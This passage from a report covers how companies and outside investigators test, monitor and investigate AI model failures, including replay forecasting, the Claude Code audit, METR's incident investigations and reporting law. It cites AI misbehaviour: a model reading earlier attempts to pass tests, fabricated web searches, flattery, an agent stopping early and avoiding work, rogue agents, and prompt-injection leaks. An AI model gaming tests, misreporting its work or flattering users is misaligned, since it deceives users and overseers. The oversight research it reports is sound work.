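Williams and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection. OpenAI has a set of tests made from real prompts that had caused bad answers. The researchers checked whether these tests could predict if a type of bad answer would become more or less common with a new model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction correctly in seven (54%). Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it correctly in 12 (92%).

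Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the old tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they had recorded no failures for any of the models and so predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the old tests were right seven times and the method they were compared with nine times. The result still suggests that past failures are a poor guide to how often a new model will misbehave. A regression test is meant only to show whether a known fault has returned.

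The firm can make these tests more general by hiding some of the variants from the engineers who write the repair. If the assistant passes the variants the engineers saw but fails the hidden ones, the engineers have fitted the repair to the examples. A hidden variant stops being useful once someone has used it to adjust the system, so the firm has to keep writing new ones. The firm also has to hide the tests from the agent. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history of earlier attempts. The test program in Anthropic's course deletes the checks from the agent's working folder.

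Software can write the variants. After Zhou and colleagues find the words that make a model refuse a harmless request, they have another model put two such phrases into a new harmless question. For example, they combined "create misleading" and "convincing hoaxes" in a question about a magic show. Two more models remove any question that might really be harmful. GPT-5 wrongly refused 73% of the resulting questions, compared with 66% of the benchmark questions they started from. But generating many variants doesn't guarantee variety. Zhou and colleagues found that almost half the prompts from an earlier tool asked the model to repeat a sentence.

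Variants like these still test only the known trigger. A broader test checks a rule that should hold for every input. For the advice firm, the rule might be that adding an expired document never changes the substance of an answer. The firm can add expired documents about mortgages or pensions to 1,000 ordinary questions and compare the answers with and without them. It doesn't need a list of correct answers to do this. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for agents because their exact output varies from run to run.

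An example in Anthropic's course shows why the rule should be broad. A programming agent at an insurer adds logging to a program that reports the status of claims. One check looks for fields that the insurer has labelled as personal data, and a broader one forbids logging any complete response. When someone deletes a line from the agent's instructions, the agent logs the complete response, including a free-text field that contains an invented customer's name and phone number. The broader check fails, but the first one passes because none of the fields is labelled as personal data.

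### Tests drawn from current use

A rule covers only the kind of fault that someone has thought of. To find other faults, companies increasingly build tests from recent use, whether or not anything went wrong. *Trace2Eval* (2026) started with about 20,000 programming sessions from June and July 2026, after removing sensitive data. It kept the 14,603 that involved code and chose 300 candidates with a similar mix of users and purposes. It then screened them for tasks hard enough to separate good agents from weaker ones. This screening helps to compare agents, but it makes the final score a poor estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

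Real sessions differ from standard tests in structure as well as subject. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions from JetBrains' programming tools. A third had at least three messages from the user, who often moved between asking questions, planning, reviewing and changing code. When the researchers split 700 standard tasks into several steps, the cost roughly doubled but the success rate didn't change consistently, so a more realistic test doesn't necessarily find more failures. One piece of work can also be spread over several sessions, which *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) joins into a single task.

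Teams need to replace these collections regularly. At Meta, some of the tools needed to run old code expire after 30 days, and others within a year. Cursor, which makes a programming agent, refreshes its tests every few months. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) reports that the tasks have roughly doubled in size since the first version. After an update in May 2026, Cursor warned that scores from different versions were not comparable. A company that changes its tests therefore has to run the old and new models on the same set to know whether a lower score comes from a worse model or a harder test.

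Meta and Cursor both find tasks by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it. This gives them a correct answer to compare with, but probably leaves out many of the sessions an investigator would most want to test, in which the agent failed so badly that the programmer gave up.

### Replaying conversations before a release

In December 2025, three OpenAI researchers described a replay method called production evaluations, which doesn't require a correct answer for each conversation. Williams and colleagues later tested the approach on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Another model counted bad answers of 20 kinds.

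To protect users' privacy, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It removed names and other identifying details automatically and published only overall rates. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' programs and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The replay would therefore miss any fault that occurs only in the excluded conversations, such as one that affects only business customers who upload contracts.

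For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions before looking at the results from real use. They changed the method after the model's release but before seeing those results. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the predictions. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15.

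Williams and colleagues also tried a simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of bad answer would be as common with GPT-5.4 as with the model before it. Overall, it did about as well as replay, which was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds but not on average. Replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those changes are the ones a company most needs to know about before a release.

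Some of the misses were serious. The replay suggested that GPT-5.2 would produce less forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 answers. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that 10.6 answers per 100,000 would encourage emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the real rate was 32.1, possibly because the new model writes only one reply to a conversation that an older model has shaped. If a model gradually draws people into relying on it, the replay may miss much of the effect.

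Replay can also reveal a kind of fault that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues report that searching the replayed answers would have found "calculator hacking", the false web searches that appeared with GPT-5.1, before the model's release. However, they worked this out afterwards, and the fault was fairly common. In the GPT-5.4 study, they could expect to notice a new kind of fault only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a fault just below that limit would still occur almost 300 times a day.

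Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the outside world. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 120,000 programming sessions by its own staff, while another model simulated the tools' replies. At first, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool replies and read-only copies of online services. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked its own model's mistakes.

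Public WildChat conversations are a poor substitute for sessions like these. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents as for the rest.

### Faults that appear only after release

Some faults depend on things that don't exist before a release, such as new habits among users or the load on the live servers. A company can limit the harm with a staged release, in which it scores the new version's answers continuously and returns to the old version if the scores fall. It should compare these scores with the old version's scores over the same period, because a busy Monday can change the scores of either version.

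Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic limits the damage better than it helps detect the cause. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 then causes about 10 failures a day instead of 1,000. If the automatic scorer catches one failure in five, it flags two of them. If it also wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, those two are mixed in with about 100 false alarms.

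The trial also has to last long enough for faults to show. The client who paid a penalty complained after three weeks, so a two-day trial would have ended without a complaint.

Live scores can miss the same problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's A/B test favoured the model that flattered its users because it measured what users liked. Cursor tracks several signs of quality and checks whether they move together. Jain reports, without giving a number, that this catches changes that score well in automatic tests but work badly for programmers.

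In *shadow deployment*, a company runs the new version on copies of live requests but shows users only the old version's answers. Jha and colleagues point out that the results are hard to reproduce, because the model's output and the surrounding systems change between runs. Shadow deployment also can't show how people would respond to the new answers.

Rolling back helps only if the old version is good and still works with everything around it. OpenAI rolled back an update that flattered users, but the version it restored also flattered them. A rollback also can't recall the nine account statements that the advice firm's assistant emailed to a stranger, and an instruction planted in the assistant's memory could remain after the rollback. For actions that can't be undone, requiring a person's approval beforehand protects better than a fast rollback.

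## What can investigators outside the company establish?

Most of the methods described so far require access to the company's records or the model. Customers, regulators and independent researchers usually have only partial access, which limits what they can conclude.

### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by the evidence they can reach:

- **White-box access** covers the model's weights, its training data and the records of how it was trained. Usually only the model's maker has all of this.
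- **Grey-box access** covers the deployed product, including logs, prompts, the retrieval store and traces of tool calls. A firm that builds on another company's model typically has this level.
- **Black-box access** covers inputs, outputs and timing. An outside regulator often starts here, and needs the maker's cooperation to see more.

Real cases don't always fit one level. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

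In their invented case of the assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, three parties investigate the same incident:

| Investigator | Main evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | Weights and fine-tuning data | Poisoned training examples led to the bad advice | High |
| Advice firm | Prompts, retrieval store, tool traces and policy logs | The suspect document doesn't reproduce the advice by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
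| Regulator | Reported outputs and tests on a stand-in model | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source could be the model or its inputs | Low |

The firm combines these findings in one report and grades each claim separately, so that readers don't trust a weak finding because it appears beside a well-supported one. But the claim with the highest grade comes from the maker, which has an interest in the outcome. Here the maker found fault with its own model. If it had blamed the firm's documents instead, the firm could have tested the documents but not the model's weights.

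The grades also depend on which question investigators are trying to answer. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak proved that an email could make Copilot leak data, even though they had no access to the model's weights. Investigators without that access have more trouble distinguishing between causes that produce the same visible behavior.

Even full access does not guarantee that investigators will find the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Anthropic had the weights and the training data when it looked for the source of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it could not identify a single root cause.

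Dehghantanha and Homayoun turn the three levels into a workflow. Investigators establish what access they have, list the evidence they can reach, copy the shortest-lived items first, and choose methods the evidence can support. If the evidence is too thin, they ask the maker for more or record the gap in their report. Nobody has yet tested the workflow on a set of real investigations, so it isn't known whether two teams using it would give the same finding the same grade.

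### Proof of which model answered

The regulator in the hypothetical case saves transcripts and the version name the maker reported, then learns that the maker has since updated the model. If the regulator repeats the questions and gets good answers, the update may have fixed the fault, or the fault may be too rare to show up in a few attempts.

This is why Dehghantanha and Homayoun want proof of which model version produced an answer. A maker can already compute a digest of the weights and sign it, and fingerprinting methods can help show whether one model derives from another. A maker could also attach a signed statement to every answer, with the time and digests of the weights, the settings and the assembled context. The advice firm would store the statement with its own logs. If the maker kept the old weights, an investigator could later check them against the digest in the statement.

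However, a signature proves only what the maker stated. If the maker's software sent a request to the wrong model, it might still sign the answer with the right model's name. Stronger proof would need secure hardware, or an inspector who could check which weights the server had loaded. The proof also has to cover the serving conditions. The faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 were in the serving software, so a digest of the weights would not have revealed them.

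Without such proof, a customer can send the same set of prompts every day and watch for a change in the answers. A sudden shift is evidence that something changed, but it doesn't identify what.

### Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code

A customer with good records can still find out a lot. According to *AMD Director Documents Claude Code's Decline*, Stella Laurenzo, director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint about Claude Code on GitHub on 2 April 2026 (issue 42796 in Claude Code's public repository). Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget* reports that Laurenzo's analysis covered 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning.

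Laurenzo had run more than 50 Claude Code sessions at a time and had the session files. In terms of the three levels, she had grey-box access to the program but black-box access to Anthropic's servers. She compared the sessions before and after 8 March:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts with signs of frustration | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| Times a user had to correct the model for avoiding responsibility | 6 | 13 |
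| User prompts per session | 35.9 | 27.9 |
| Alerts from a script that looked for attempts to stop early or avoid work | 0 | 173 |

Claude Code also read about a third as much code before each edit, and rewrote whole files twice as often.

Some of these measures are stronger evidence than others. The frustration figures come from more than 18,000 prompts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise from 6 corrections to 13 is much weaker evidence. If use was the same in both periods and nothing had changed, 19 corrections would split at least this unevenly toward the later period about 8% of the time. The zero for the script is weak evidence unless Laurenzo also ran it on the earlier sessions. Fewer prompts per session could mean that users finished sooner or that they gave up. The change in how much code the model read is probably the best evidence, because it is a direct measure of the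 model's behavior and doesn't depend on anyone's mood.

Laurenzo inferred that the model was reasoning less. She couldn't measure this directly after early March because Anthropic had begun to hide the reasoning, and the hidden share rose from 1.5% to 100% in about a week. But each hidden block still had a signature, a string of code that Anthropic's servers attached. In older blocks, where she could see both, signature length closely tracked reasoning length (a correlation of 0.97). By this measure, the reasoning had shrunk by about two thirds in late February, before Anthropic hid it.

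This is a clever use of leftover data, but it assumes that Anthropic didn't change how it made the signatures. If it had, they could have become shorter while the model reasoned as much as before.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, replied on the forum Hacker News that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned. This is compatible with Laurenzo's estimate that most of the drop came before the reasoning was hidden. Cherny also pointed to the lower default effort setting and to an earlier change, on 9 February, that let Opus 4.6 set how long it reasoned.

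Anthropic's account, published three weeks after the audit, only partly supports Laurenzo's explanation. The lower default effort fits it, since that change came four days before her dividing date. The other two causes came too late to explain most of her data. The caching bug began on 26 March, but her script's 173 alerts came from the 17 days after 8 March. The word limit came two weeks after she filed the complaint.

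Anthropic's account also doesn't list any fault that would explain a drop in February. Either the estimate from the signatures was misleading, or the model did reason less and Anthropic didn't consider that a cause of the complaints. An outsider can't tell which, because only Anthropic has the full reasoning.

Laurenzo also couldn't rerun her February tasks on Anthropic's February servers, so changes in her projects may account for some of the difference. A customer could test one explanation, the effort setting, by running the same tasks at medium and high effort, but that wouldn't reproduce what the servers were doing in February.

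### The access METR asked for

The research organisation METR wants outsiders to have much more than a customer's records. METR's *Updates* lists a post of 28 July 2026 on how independent researchers could investigate serious incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth. It asked for four kinds of access:

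- **Models:** investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.
- **Transcripts:** they should get complete transcripts of the relevant runs, or the environments needed to reconstruct them.
- **Staff:** they should be able to interview employees.
- **Training data:** they should be able to search it with a language model, for example to count similar incidents during training.

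For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and proposes narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

Access to the models matters most for finding a cause. With transcripts alone, investigators can reconstruct events and form hypotheses, but they can't restart a run with one thing changed. They need training data to find out how the model acquired the behaviour.

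### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 July, the day after METR's post, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic announced its own agreement with METR on 9 September, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
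| Running the models | Not the main model involved | Not specified in the announcement |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, selected by OpenAI | Includes runs from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training | How the behaviour arose was out of scope | Not specified in the announcement |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the investigation | No veto under terms announced in October, but narrow redactions allowed |

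At OpenAI, the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions. METR reports that these didn't cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work or how well the company had conducted its own investigation. The investigators had raw reasoning text, which outsiders almost never see, but they couldn't run experiments on the model responsible for about 95% of the agents. That model was unavailable, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

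The investigators found a good way to check whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. The agents had left messages in a shared store, which OpenAI supplied separately. The investigators picked 100 of these messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many of the transcripts were missing small parts, so they put the share of recorded activity at a little over 90%. Both sources came from OpenAI, but comparing them could still reveal a gap in either one.

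The first visit was meant to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and the extra data led them to revise and expand their report substantially. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its conclusions would have been less reliable.

### The dispute over independence

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticised these terms. It reported that OpenAI had dictated them, limited the scope to a single week and allowed the researchers in for only a few days. The scope formally covered 18 days, but nearly all the data came from the last seven. METR, by contrast, called the exercise an excellent precedent. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of the company's computing credits.

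Both assessments are reasonable. The investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and explained the limits of their work. But OpenAI decided what they could investigate, and they would need its consent to investigate again. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts have also questioned the independence of evaluators whom the companies choose.

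The right to publish has been another point of conflict. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access to its systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, though they could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

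Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they kept all their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers never see vetoed reviews, so the published ones can't show how often companies use a veto.

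Companies have some reason to be careful about giving outsiders access. METR itself had two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers didn't obtain sensitive information in either case.

METR does not appear to have published its report on the Anthropic incidents yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that the report METR released on 5 November concerns a different subject. METR's list of updates had no report on the incidents as of 23 November, though it also omits the August report on OpenAI. Anthropic has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of it, but repeating the experiments requires access to the model.

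### What the law requires in December 2026

An investigator who can't count on a company's consent may have to rely on the law. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but they apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. An assistant that only answers questions about savings accounts would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the records must be good enough to identify risks and reconstruct how the system functioned. Providers, which supply the systems, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months under Article 19, and deployers, which use the systems, must do the same under Article 26. Six months would be long enough for a client who complains after three weeks, but the Act doesn't explicitly require firms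 to store the assembled context.

Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report it, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

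These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 depends on the same definition of high risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting.

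| Rule | Main duty | Must the company explain the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 12 and 19 | Record events and keep the logs | No |
| EU, Article 26 | Keep logs and report serious incidents | No, only a notice |
| EU, Article 73 | Report, investigate and correct | It must investigate, but the Act sets no standard for the explanation |
| California | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No, a short description is enough |
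| New York, from 2027 | Report within 72 hours | No, a short description is enough |

The American laws also cover only a narrow range of failures. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that injures nobody may fall outside the law. It could still qualify under another part of the definition, for example if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Ordinary failures such as flattery or bad advice about a savings account would not normally qualify.

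The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, has the clearest requirement to identify the cause of a failure. Under the final version, makers of the most capable models should include a root cause analysis in their reports of serious incidents. The analysis should describe the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Companies send the report to the authorities, and the code does not give affected customers a right to see it.

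For a customer like the advice firm, the contract with the model's maker may therefore matter more than any of these laws. The firm could ask the maker to state the exact model version with every answer, give notice before each update, and keep old versions available for replays. It would have to negotiate these terms before a failure, while the maker still has a reason to agree.
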